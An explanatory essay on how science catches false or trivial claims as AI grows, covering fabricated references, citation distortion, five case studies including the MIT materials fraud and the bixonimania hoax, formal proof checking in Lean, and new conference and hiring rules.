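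Fabricated references are easier to confirm, because a checker can search for the cited paper and see whether it exists. One study found that 1 in 2,828 papers had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, compared with 1 in 277 in early 2026. Language models are known for producing plausible references to papers that don't exist, so this tenfold rise is a strong sign of unchecked AI text. The count does not detect AI directly, however.

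The rate of invented references also measures falsehood, but of a minor kind. The trial of evening walks could be sound even if a sentence in the introduction cites a study that does not exist. But an invented reference shows that no author, reviewer or editor looked it up, which lowers confidence that they checked anything else. Under 0.4% of papers contain one, far below the share of manuscripts with AI-written prose at *Organization Science*. Most authors who use language models may be checking their references or using models that rarely invent them.

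### Large fields and their canons

All these counts concern papers as they arrive. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) studied how the volume of papers affects a field, whoever writes them. They use "canon" to mean a field's most-cited papers, a looser meaning than the set of claims that researchers treat as settled.

They predicted that new work would struggle to enter the canon of a large field, for two reasons. First, overloaded readers and reviewers understand a new paper by relating it to famous ones, so authors cite famous papers to show where their work belongs, and ideas that don't relate to those papers go unread. Second, a good idea usually spreads from one group of researchers to the next, but if many arrive at once, each may lose its audience to the others before it spreads far.

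To test this, they analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. Physics Today's *its all too much* gives the period as 1960 to 2014. They treated each subject in each year as one observation and compared years with many papers to years with few. One measure was the correlation between the rankings of the 50 most-cited papers in consecutive years, which would be 1 if the order stayed the same and near 0 if one year's order were no guide to the next year's.

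Another measure was disruption, which depends on how later papers cite a given paper:

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only its references. If later sleep researchers cite the trial of evening walks and stop citing the exercise studies it built on, a is large, D is positive, and the trial has displaced those studies. If they cite the trial alongside them, D is negative.

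The table gives values that Chu and Evans's fitted trends predict for a small field and a large one.

| | 1,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between one year's ranking of the top 50 papers and the next | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| New papers that disrupt earlier work (D above 0) | 49% | 13% |
| New papers among the most disruptive 5% | 8.8% | 0.6% |
| Median time for a successful paper to reach the most-cited 0.1% | 9 years | under a year |

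The last row applies only to the few papers that become famous, so it is not necessarily good news for new ideas. In a large field, a paper that doesn't become famous almost at once hardly ever does. Citations also become more unequal as a field grows. When electrical and electronic engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% received 8.6% of citations. When it published 100,000, the most-cited 1% received 16.7%, and the share of the least-cited half fell from 43.7% to just over 20%.

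These counts don't show that the new papers are false or trivial. A field might stop replacing its most-cited papers because they are correct and nothing better has come along. But a field that rarely replaces them also keeps any errors they contain, and the volume of new papers makes an important correction harder to notice.

Chu and Evans could not rule out that time, rather than size, makes a field's canon stable. A young field may try many approaches until it settles on a productive one. Its canon then stays the same because it works, and its success attracts researchers. In that case, the stable canon would cause the field's growth rather than result from it.

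Their supplement, *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, tests this in part. After adjustment for calendar year and subject, a tenfold increase in papers went with a rise of 0.09 in the correlation between one year's top 50 and the next, about as much as 15 years of ageing. The unadjusted rise in the table is about 0.25, so time and subject account for most of the apparent effect of size. They also followed individual authors in electrical engineering. When the field was ten times larger, the same author's citations were about two percentage points more likely to go to the most-cited 0.1% of papers. This makes it less likely that the pattern comes only from new generations of researchers with different habits, but it does not show that size is the cause.

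Physics Today also questioned whether subjects as broad as applied physics are the right unit to analyse, since averaging over them might produce spurious correlations. Progress may happen in specialities so small that the database doesn't separate them, and Chu and Evans accept that testing this would require finer categories.

The data end eight years before ChatGPT, so applying them to AI means extrapolating. The adjusted estimate suggests that if a field's output doubled, as arXiv's has in two years, the correlation would rise by only about 0.03. A tenfold increase, which some forecasters expect from AI agents, would have a larger effect, though still smaller than the unadjusted figures imply.

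Language models may also change which papers authors find. Kusumegi and colleagues found that after adopting them, authors cited work that was on average 0.38 years younger and 2.3% less cited, relative to authors who did not adopt them. Both changes are small, but they go against the entrenchment of highly cited papers that Chu and Evans describe. By contrast, citations to papers that use AI as a research method are more concentrated on a few highly cited papers than citations to other papers are.

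## Five claims followed from publication to correction

Following a single claim from publication to correction can show which filters it passed, why it got through them and who caught the problem. It can't show how often those filters fail, because a case becomes known only when someone exposes it. False claims that nobody checked are missing, and so are those that a reviewer quietly stopped. Of the five claims below, one came from a study that its university disowned, one was a deliberate hoax, and three came from researchers working in the ordinary way.

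### Ego depletion

Ego depletion is the idea that self-control draws on a limited supply that runs down with use. Roy Baumeister and colleagues proposed it in 1998 after an experiment in which hungry students sat in front of radishes and fresh chocolate biscuits. Students allowed to eat only the radishes gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about eight minutes, while those allowed to eat the chocolate kept trying for about 19.

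The claim passed peer review many times. By 2010, Martin Hagger and colleagues had pooled 198 tests and found an average effect of d = 0.62, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. For sleep, with a standard deviation of 45 minutes, that would be a gain of 28 minutes. Most of the tests were conceptual replications, which used different tiring tasks and measures of self-control. This variety should make a finding more robust, but it also makes failures easy to excuse, because a team that found no effect could blame its choice of task and never write up the experiment.

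Researchers built further theories on the effect, including one that willpower runs on blood sugar, and Baumeister co-wrote a bestselling book called *Willpower* (2011).

In 2014, Evan Carter and Michael McCullough reanalysed the 2010 collection and found strong signs of publication bias and some indication that the true effect was zero. Hagger then led a direct test in which 23 laboratories followed one preregistered procedure with 2,141 participants. The result, published in 2016, was d = 0.04 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.15), which is less than two minutes on the sleep scale. Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs objected that the computer task had not really taxed people's self-control. Vohs and colleagues ran a second project with different procedures, 36 laboratories and 3,531 participants, and in 2021 reported d = 0.06. A small effect could still exist, but nothing close to 0.62 fits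 these data.

The first large direct test came 18 years after the first experiment. The old studies remain in the literature, and Chauhan warns that AI systems that retrieve only those studies could propose the idea again. A specialist would easily spot one such proposal, but thousands would create a backlog for the few people able to judge them.

### A muscle disease and its citations

Inclusion body myositis is a rare disease that weakens the muscles of older people. In the early 1990s, researchers reported that patients' muscle fibres contained β-amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. This led to the claim that the muscle produces the protein, which then injures the muscle.

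Journals published data for and against the claim, but later authors increasingly repeated it as background knowledge. Steven Greenberg, a neurologist who specialised in the disease, traced how this happened in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (*BMJ*, 2009).

Greenberg collected all the English-language papers he could find in PubMed, the main index of medical research, that addressed the claim, 242 in total. He read what each one stated about β-amyloid and which papers it cited in support, then drew them as a network of papers linked by 675 citations. A citation path is a chain of these links that a reader might follow to trace a statement back towards its evidence. Greenberg counted 220,553 paths that supported the claim.

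Many citation paths can lead back to very little evidence. Suppose a paper cites five reviews, each of those cites the same five older reviews, and each of the older ones cites the same two experiments. A reader could follow 50 paths (5 × 5 × 2), and each would end at one of the two experiments.

The network also showed which evidence authors had ignored. Ten papers contained original data relevant to the claim. Of the 214 citations to them, 94% went to the four that supported it. The six that weakened or contradicted it received about 13 in total, although they would have received about 128 if authors had cited all ten equally. Greenberg called this citation bias. He also described amplification, in which papers without any relevant data add to a claim's apparent support by repeating it, and invention, in which a hypothesis comes to be accepted as fact only because later authors cite it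 as one.

Differences in quality might explain part of the citation gap, since weak experiments deserve fewer citations, but they can't explain amplification or invention, which make a claim seem more authoritative without adding data. Researchers had also based funding requests on the claim. Greenberg used freedom-of-information law to obtain text from grants funded by the US National Institutes of Health and found the same distortions in it.

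The correction came about 17 years after the first reports, from reading 242 papers, without a new experiment. It showed that confidence in the claim came far more from citations than from data, but it did not show that β-amyloid is harmless to muscle.

Peer reviewers could have caught some of this, but only by opening the cited papers. *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications* describes how hard it is for people to detect errors in the way authors report their sources. *Micropublications* proposes that authors cite individual claims instead of whole papers, in a format that links each claim to its data. Readers could then trace a claim to its evidence without rebuilding the citation network by hand, as Greenberg had to.

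### The MIT materials preprint

In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted the preprint *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It reported that a large US company had introduced an AI tool for designing materials to 1,018 scientists in three randomly assigned waves. Scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, with the best researchers nearly doubling their output and the bottom third gaining little.

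No journal had accepted the paper, but it had passed several less formal checks. *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, a Wall Street Journal report by Dugan and Lahart, describes a first talk in June 2024 to about two dozen students and professors, and a well-received seminar that November at the National Bureau of Economic Research. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, and David Autor, a leading labour economist, praised the work publicly. *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a post in The BS Detector newsletter by a writer trained in materials science, says the student's website listed an invitation to revise and resubmit from *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*. None of these steps normally involves contacting the company that supplied the data. MIT's economists have since discussed examining students' raw data.

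A witness cited the paper to Congress in the month it appeared. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists the European Central Bank and the Congressional Research Service among the bodies that referred to it. The forum post *A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted* reports that academic papers had cited it dozens of times, and that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours had used it to argue that human-level AI could arrive by 2030.

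The first person known to have challenged the preprint was Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who had led machine-learning teams at Amazon. He thought the tool sounded too good for the date when the company had supposedly introduced it. He could think of only two US materials companies with that many scientists, 3M and Corning, and he wondered why either would keep such a success secret. He emailed Acemoglu and Autor on 5 January 2025, about six weeks after the preprint appeared. They investigated and took the matter to MIT's disciplinary committee in February.

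MIT announced on 16 May, in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Corning and 3M told the Journal that they had not run the experiment or shared data. Dugan and Lahart write that the student appears to have invented the entire study. He told other students that the data were real and that he had faked only the agreement allowing him to use them.

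The public correction came less than six months after the preprint, which is fast. But MIT's review was confidential, so readers had no warning for more than four months after Elkan's email, and the student presented the work at another workshop in March. Acemoglu and Autor said they spoke out because the paper, though unpublished, was affecting forecasts about AI and science.

Some of the warning signs were visible in the text. The BS Detector points out that almost every analysis gave a clean, significant result, and that the paper used a single score to compare the novelty of materials as different as alloys and polymers. Earlier drafts, which few people saw, had other signs, such as a drop in the number of research teams from 421 to 221 between April and September 2024. The newsletter's author doubts that reviewers at an economics journal would have noticed the problems with the materials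 science, and suggests that public comments on arXiv would have let materials scientists warn economists sooner.

These signs are easier to see in hindsight. The same author had read the press coverage months earlier but never opened the paper, because its claim that AI tools made researchers more productive seemed unsurprising. A high prior is a good reason to believe an honest study, but it also makes people less likely to check for dishonesty.

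### Bixonimania

In 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania. Its supposed signs were sore eyes and pinkish eyelids after long exposure to screens. The team described it in blog posts and two preprints to see whether chatbots would pick it up.

They also made the preprints easy to expose. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that the lead author's surname translates roughly as "loser" and that neither his university nor its city exists. The acknowledgements thanked colleagues aboard the Starship Enterprise, and the text stated that the whole paper was made up.

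The preprints still appeared online, because nobody reviews a preprint for truth, and the invented disease then reached the chatbots. They eventually suggested bixonimania after Osmanovic Thunström described pink eyelids, rejected conjunctivitis and allergies, and mentioned long hours at a screen. She was surprised to find no human filter between preprints and medical answers.

A peer-reviewed article then cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. After that, she says, chatbots treated the disease as better established. Apparently, neither the article's authors nor its reviewers had read the source. The authors may have found the reference in another paper or had an AI tool collect it. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework* calls the first practice an invisible triangular citation, in which authors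 learn of a source through an intermediary but cite only the source. Sharp admits in *In the age of AI, we must double down on the skills* that she has copied references this way, and warns that doing so is now riskier because the copied reference may not exist.

The journal retracted the article over its authors' objections, about two years after the hoax began and only after *Nature* had asked about it. The retraction was for an error that a careful reader could have found in a minute. A viral thread about the hoax then falsely claimed that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with bixonimania. The 40 million figure was an estimate of how many health questions people ask ChatGPT each day.

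The experiment shows that a fake disease can spread from a preprint to a chatbot to a journal. But Osmanovic Thunström has not reported how often the chatbots named the disease across a fixed set of questions, and newer models may behave differently. One citation was published. She hopes that reviewers elsewhere removed references to bixonimania before publication, but has no way of knowing whether or how often they did.

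### HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer check that a message or website is genuine. Its designers, an international team of cryptographers, claimed that forging its signatures would be impractical even for a future quantum computer, and that it was unusually compact and fast.

They published the design in 2022 and entered it in a competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to choose new signature standards. Competitions like this filter schemes by inviting people to attack them, and each failed attack makes other cryptographers more confident in a scheme. HAWK survived two rounds over two years, and NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) lists it among the schemes still in contention on 14 May 2026.

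Little depended on HAWK when it failed. Other researchers had studied it and the mathematics behind it, but no deployed system used it.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of the HAWK signature scheme. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. The person directing it was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly gave advice about managing the project. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and published the attack on 28 July. According to Qtonic Quantum (2026), a security company that followed the discussion on NIST's public forum, a cryptographer there confirmed the result within about five hours, and the designers withdrew HAWK roughly 17 hours after the announcement. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* records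 the withdrawal. The checking took longer than 17 hours, since the designers had already had weeks to examine the attack.

The full-strength versions of HAWK are still far too hard for any computer to break. Larger keys would restore the intended security but make the scheme too inefficient to compete, and efficiency was the reason for using it.

In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Léo Ducas, one of the designers, recalls three or four earlier attacks that nearly succeeded. Daan van Gent, who had worked on one of them, thinks that only a modest step was missing. A person reached similar results later the same week. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer's blog post, also notes that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. It adds that too few people study problems like this for anyone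 to be certain that no better attacks exist, so the two years of review had involved less searching than it seemed.

The attack was also easy to check. Anthropic supplied code that recovers the key of a weakened version of HAWK in a few hours, so a sceptic could run it. On the same day, the company published a second result from the same model, a faster attack on a reduced version of AES, the standard cipher that protects most internet traffic. Nobody can run that attack, because it would still take far too long. The model found it in about a week, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. At that rate, a model that produced one such result a week would keep about nine people busy checking.

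### Interest and the speed of checking

| Claim | Made public | Publicly corrected | Time | What the correction took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willpower runs out with use | 1998 | 2016 | 18 years | Testing 2,141 people in 23 laboratories |
| β-amyloid injures muscle | 1992 | 2009 | 17 years | Reading 242 papers and mapping their citations |
| An AI tool greatly speeds up materials research | November 2024 | May 2025 | Under 6 months | Asking which company had supplied the data |
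| Bixonimania exists | 2024 | 2026 | About 2 years | Reading the preprint |
| HAWK is as secure as its designers intended | December 2022 | July 2026 | 3 years 7 months | 60 hours of work by an AI model, then running code |

The materials preprint attracted the most attention in its first weeks and was refuted fastest, but cryptography has faster examples. On 25 June 2026, a preprint proposed an attack on HAWK much stronger than the one Anthropic later published, though its authors warned that they had not tested the assumptions behind it. Saarinen (2026), in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, describes using AI models to build the attack over 48 hours and finding that one assumption failed. He published the rebuttal ten days after the preprint appeared. In early August, another researcher announced a quantum algorithm for a problem that matters to the new standards, and by mid-August other cryptographers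 had shown that it did not work.

Bixonimania was much easier to check than any of these, but the disease was obscure and minor, so few readers had a reason to look it up. Readers also had little reason to check the β-amyloid claim once it became a routine sentence in the introductions of other papers. Authors who repeated it were usually trying to get to their own results.

However, interesting claims are not always checked quickly. Ego depletion was among the best-known ideas in psychology, and it lasted longest of the five claims. Its fame led to hundreds of experiments, but most of the researchers wanted to extend the idea, and failed experiments were hard to publish. Cryptographers become famous for breaking famous schemes, so interest in HAWK led to attempts to refute it. A cryptographer can also test an attack on a computer, while the psychologists needed thousands of volunteers.

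The table probably understates how long it takes to correct dull claims, because it leaves out false claims that nobody has corrected. Those are more likely to be dull, since exposing a false claim that nobody cares about takes as much work as exposing a famous one and brings much less credit. Bixonimania would probably still be in the journal if its inventor had not been watching for someone to believe it.

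## Mathematics, where a computer can check correctness

Mathematicians use proofs rather than experiments to settle whether a claim is true, and a computer can check every step of a proof written in a suitable formal language. AI could therefore produce large numbers of mathematical results that are almost all true. This makes mathematics the closest thing to a test case for what happens when true but trivial results are abundant, because readers can leave correctness to a machine and decide only which results deserve their attention.

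### What a proof checker does

A formal proof is a proof written so that a computer program can check each step. OpenAI and Anthropic mathematicians used Lean, a programming language that is also a proof checker, for their largest results of 2026. This complete Lean theorem proves that adding two even numbers gives an even number:

```
theorem even_add_even (a b k m : Nat) (ha : a = 2 * k) (hb : b = 2 * m) :
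    a + b = 2 * (k + m) := by
  rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]
```

The first two lines are the statement that if a is twice k and b is twice m, then a + b is twice k + m. The last line is the proof, which tells Lean to replace a with 2k and b with 2m, then multiply out the right-hand side. Both sides are then 2k + 2m, so Lean accepts the theorem. If the statement had k * m instead of k + m, Lean would have reported an error.

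In Lean, commands such as "rw" build a longer proof out of elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each step against the rules of logic. The check is the same whether a person, an AI model or a random search came up with the steps. An author can skip a step by writing "sorry", or add an assumption as an axiom, but Lean can list every gap and axiom that a theorem depends on.

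Barring a bug in Lean's kernel, the false-positive rate is zero, so every claim Lean accepts is true, whatever its prior probability. In the long-shot batch, ordinary tests produced more false findings than true ones, but an AI system that found formal proofs for 80% of the true claims would produce 40 theorems and no false findings. The system could also make 10,000 attempts at a proof and report only the one that Lean accepted, whereas reporting only the significant result from 10,000 analyses of the evening walk trial would be p-hacking.

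But Lean does not check whether the formal statement expresses what its author meant. A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3, and whether an odd one exists is an old unsolved problem. Suppose someone writes the definition in Lean and forgets to exclude the number itself from its divisors. The number 1 then counts as perfect, because its only divisor is 1, and Lean will accept a very short proof that an odd perfect number exists. Every step of that proof is valid, so someone has to read the definition to catch the mistake.

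Lean also does not check whether a theorem matters. A short script could generate a million correct sums, starting with 1 + 1 = 2, and Lean would accept them all even though nobody needs them.

### The results of 2026

AI systems solved several famous problems in 2026, and some of the solutions are much easier to check than others. The Jacobian conjecture holds that functions that never fold or crush space around any point can always be reversed. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude Fable model to find a counterexample. A sceptic can check it by computing one determinant and confirming that several inputs give the same output.

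*What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that on 20 November Alpöge posted a four-page note announcing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, and he posted a Lean archive of 17 million lines with the note. At 50 lines a page, the archive would fill 340,000 pages, far too many to check by hand. Mathematicians can be sure the theorem is true without reading the archive, but they will not learn from it why the theorem is true.

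People can still dispute the credit for a proof that a computer has checked. In September, OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can "blow up", giving a fluid infinite speed at some point. The company said Lean had certified the proof, which Scientific American described as all but guaranteeing that it is correct. The magazine also reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had accused OpenAI of taking up the problem after learning that he and Alpöge were using a particular method on a related one. OpenAI denied this. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) discusses whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished work.

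OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, dated 4 December, shows that a formal proof may cover only part of what a set of papers claims. Topologists call two spaces equivalent if their points can be matched one to one, continuously in both directions. A stricter standard also requires the match to be smooth in both directions. The conjecture held that any smooth four-dimensional space equivalent to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere by the looser standard is also equivalent to it by the stricter one. OpenAI's model constructed an "exotic" sphere that meets only the looser standard, and one such sphere is enough to disprove the conjecture.

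Lean accepted the proof that this sphere exists. The six accompanying papers also claim that there are infinitely many exotic spheres and give the exact value of a related geometric quantity, but the formal proof covers neither (GeekRadar (2026), *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?*). The lead paper reaches the main result by a different argument, which has no Lean proof yet. Kim Morrison, who helped develop the mathematical tools behind that argument, joked that it might therefore be "nonsense" and invited others and their AIs to help formalise it (Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*).

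Checking a theorem's statement takes far less reading than checking its proof. *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) began with the statement and found that the theorem is the negation of a version of the conjecture adapted from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The auditors also searched the 327,902 lines of OpenAI's Lean files for skipped steps and added axioms, and found none outside a placeholder file.

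Famous problems are a small part of what mathematicians now do with AI. By late November 2026, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026). This figure does not show how many theorems AI proved, because a disclosure can cover anything from a tidied paragraph to an entire proof, and some authors may use AI without disclosing it.

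When a paper has no formal proof, reviewers still have to look for errors. Woodruff and colleagues used Google's Gemini models to prove results in computer science and other fields, and they describe mistakes, such as wrong constants and invalid assumptions, that the model corrected only after researchers pointed them out. Mathematics is only partly protected from a flood of uncertain results, though AI tools that turn ordinary proofs into formal ones could extend the protection.

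### Problems as a stand-in for understanding

Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners argue in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (11 September 2026) that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but their central argument is that solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, whoever solved a famous problem had almost certainly found a new idea, which other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying until a student could learn it from a textbook.

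In this argument, a solved problem was a reliable sign that people had learned something, much as polished prose was a sign of a careful study, because people could not solve such problems without learning. The sign becomes less reliable when a company can produce the solution without anyone learning much. The medallists add that companies rush to announce results without a proper write-up or citations to earlier work. They warn that AI-conceived ideas will never become "fully alive" unless mathematicians are willing to develop them and integrate them into the canon.

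There is some evidence for the complaint about citations. Melanie Wood, a mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, said that she and her colleagues found very similar ideas in the literature that the AI's proof had not credited. She would have called the omission professional malpractice if a person had known of the earlier work and not cited it. Nobody has had time to test the larger fear that mass-produced theorems will "destroy fertile ground".

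More than 7,200 people signed the declaration within five days, but Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, did not. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) writes that mathematicians fall along a spectrum. Some want understanding and work on problems to get it, while others, including him, mainly want to solve problems and use understanding to do so. He worries that the letter implies the second group's temperament is wrong.

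Gowers agrees that people learn from working on a problem even when they fail. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with cubes. He failed, but he discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers that later helped him understand polynomials. He did not know that Euler had settled the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier. So people can still learn from working on a solved problem, at least if they have not seen the solution, although Gowers might not have tried if he had known about Euler's result.

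In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that mathematicians' idea of understanding has always changed. He points out that they already accept the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages, more than any individual can fully absorb, and that they routinely use theorems they have not fully understood. Nguyen's employer has an interest in the answer, but his example is good. It weakens the claim that mathematics depends on somebody understanding every proof, though not the claim that most mathematicians want understanding.

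M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists that understanding matters more than results, but objects that universities and journals have rewarded results for decades. Postdocs are judged by their lists of publications, and departments count papers and citations. He finds it strange to blame machines for becoming very efficient at producing what the profession asked for, and thinks the medallists missed a chance to propose different rewards.

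Doğan's reply is the most useful for deciding what to do. If universities hire people by counting theorems, researchers will use AI to produce more theorems, whatever the medallists or the AI companies say about understanding. The same argument applies outside mathematics. The business schools that responded most to a publication ranking also sent more AI-assisted papers to *Organization Science*.

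András Juhász, an Oxford mathematician, opposes keeping problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he points out that people developed large parts of mathematics for their beauty, and that many later proved useful in practice. It is therefore risky to discard correct results because they look trivial. Mathematicians needn't read them all, though, because a searchable store of checked theorems would keep them available until somebody needed one.

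### How theoretical computer scientists responded

Theoretical computer scientists prove theorems about what computers can and cannot do efficiently, and they publish many of their best results at the STOC conference. The 2025 and 2026 editions each received about 800 submissions. The 2027 committee expected between 1,200 and 1,600, or many more if it didn't introduce new rules. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* attributes the increase to AI making it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding the problem, the area or why anyone studies it.

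The committee, which has 99 members, adopted five changes as experiments:

- Each author may appear on at most five submissions.
- Submissions carry the authors' names, and every listed author must be human.
- Submissions are public, and authors must also post them on arXiv, which has since begun limiting submissions itself.
- An author must record a talk of 20 to 30 minutes explaining the work.
- Authors and reviewers may use language models but must disclose substantive use.

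The STOC list shows 1,665 submissions, about twice the usual number and above the committee's expected range. The cap may have stopped some prolific authors from submitting dozens of papers, and nobody knows how many papers would have come without it. But a cap on each author does little to limit the total when the number of authors grows. If every paper had three authors, about 1,000 people could have produced all 1,665 without exceeding the cap.

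Doubling the submissions makes selection harder even if every theorem is true. If the conference accepted 200 of 800 submissions and then 200 of 1,665, its acceptance rate would fall from 25% to 12%. If its reviewers agreed about as well as those at NeurIPS did in 2021, a second committee would also accept about 40% of the accepted papers, down from about half.

The talk requirement is the most original of the rules because it tests understanding directly. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a visible human author to present the talk, and allow reviewers to reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. The talk cannot repair a gap in the proof, and reviewers do not have to watch it. Watching every talk once would take about 700 hours, or seven hours for each committee member. An author could have a model write the theorem and then study it until the talk was convincing, but that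 would arguably be a success, since the author would then understand the result and could answer questions about it at the conference.

Publishing the names may lead STOC's reviewers to favour famous authors, as reviewers elsewhere have done. A newcomer with an important theorem may then find it harder to get a paper accepted. But the committee wanted authors to stand behind their work, and knowing the names makes conflicts of interest easier to avoid.

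FOCS, the other leading conference in the field, has not yet chosen its rules for 2027. In *FOCS community survey*, Rabani, Canetti and Servedio ask researchers which of its traditional goals should remain priorities, including selecting the top papers, spreading results and introducing young researchers to the field. Selecting the top papers takes more work when submissions double, but the other two goals may not depend on ranking papers.

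Job applications have the same weakness as conference submissions. In *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described a proposal from a group of theory faculty. They urge hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them. A fourth recent paper would then not help a candidate, so the best use of AI would be to improve three papers instead of writing many more. The rule works only if committees follow it, and a committee that privately prefers a long publication list can still find one online.

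Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) make a similar case for mathematics departments in *Mathematics of the Future*. They report that a language model can now produce a decent result, and sometimes an excellent one, within an hour and with little or no human help. They therefore want hiring to rely more on talks, discussion, oral examination and collaborative work. These methods take much more time per candidate than counting papers, and they may favour confident speakers over careful thinkers. Nobody has yet compared the people hired this way with those hired from publication lists.

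### Where no checker exists

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Formal mathematics is among the most verifiable kinds of research. Lean can check an attempted proof immediately, so a model can try again thousands of times. When a model designs a sleep trial, there is no feedback until volunteers have finished the trial, and even then the results are noisy. In tests of AI-written papers, agents likewise did far better at the engineering than at answering open research questions.

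So the speed of progress in mathematics is weak evidence that AI will soon produce equally trustworthy findings in medicine or psychology. AI could still help there, because parts of empirical papers can be verified. An agent can reproduce the analysis, and Lean could confirm that a statistical method has its claimed properties. Some fields lie in between, such as cryptography, where a sceptic can sometimes test an attack by running it, as with HAWK.

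Lean can check the calculations in an empirical paper but not its most important assumptions. A formal proof shows that a conclusion follows from its axioms, and mathematicians share a short list of axioms. In the evening walk trial, the equivalent of the axioms would include that the volunteers existed and took the walks, that the sensors worked, and that the researcher reported every measure.

The experience of having too many correct papers does carry over to other fields. If AI agents became good enough to reproduce every analysis and rerun every test on fresh records, editors in those fields would, like STOC, have more sound papers than they could compare. Capping submissions and counting only a few works per candidate would make as much sense there as for theorists, because neither rule depends on a proof checker.

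The recorded talk would transfer less well to other fields. At STOC, it tests whether an author understands a result whose proof other people can check separately. In a field without a checker, reviewers might take a good talk as evidence that the finding is true. Economists responded well to the MIT student's seminar on AI and materials research.

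## Rationing review: models and new rules

Achim cites data from a major submission system, where researchers accepted 43% of invitations to review in 2018 but only 22% in 2024, by which time editors were sending more than twice as many. At those rates, an editor who needs two reviewers has to ask about nine people, up from about five. The decline began long before language models. At six ecology and evolution journals, 56% of invitations led to a completed review in 2003, and 37% did in 2015.

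These figures are compatible with researchers reviewing as much as before. If invitations doubled while the acceptance rate halved, people agreed to write about the same number of reviews, but demand grew. In most markets, a shortage would push up the price until more people offered their time. Bergstrom and Gross (2026), in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, point out that journals traditionally don't pay reviewers, so they have no wage to raise. Journals therefore have to ration review by choosing which papers get it and how much each one gets.

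### How cheap papers misdirect reviewers' time

In Achim's model, each researcher knows how good her project is, but the editor sees only its scope, meaning how much the paper attempts. The editor announces in advance how closely reviewers will examine papers of each scope, and researchers choose the combination of scope and scrutiny that suits them best. They want close scrutiny because a claim that survives it counts as an established contribution, but producing scope takes work. Reviewers volunteer more time when an hour of reviewing establishes more, on average. The editor tries to use that time to maximize "verified knowledge", Achim's term for the expected scientific value that reviews establish.

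Suppose a journal gives a light review to a paper with a single trial of evening walks and a thorough review to one that adds three more experiments. A weak researcher would work up to five weeks to get the thorough review, but the three experiments would take him six, at two weeks each, so he submits the single trial. A strong researcher would work up to eight weeks for the thorough review, which her claims are more likely to survive, so she runs the three experiments. The editor can tell the two researchers apart by what they submit, without knowing how good either project is.

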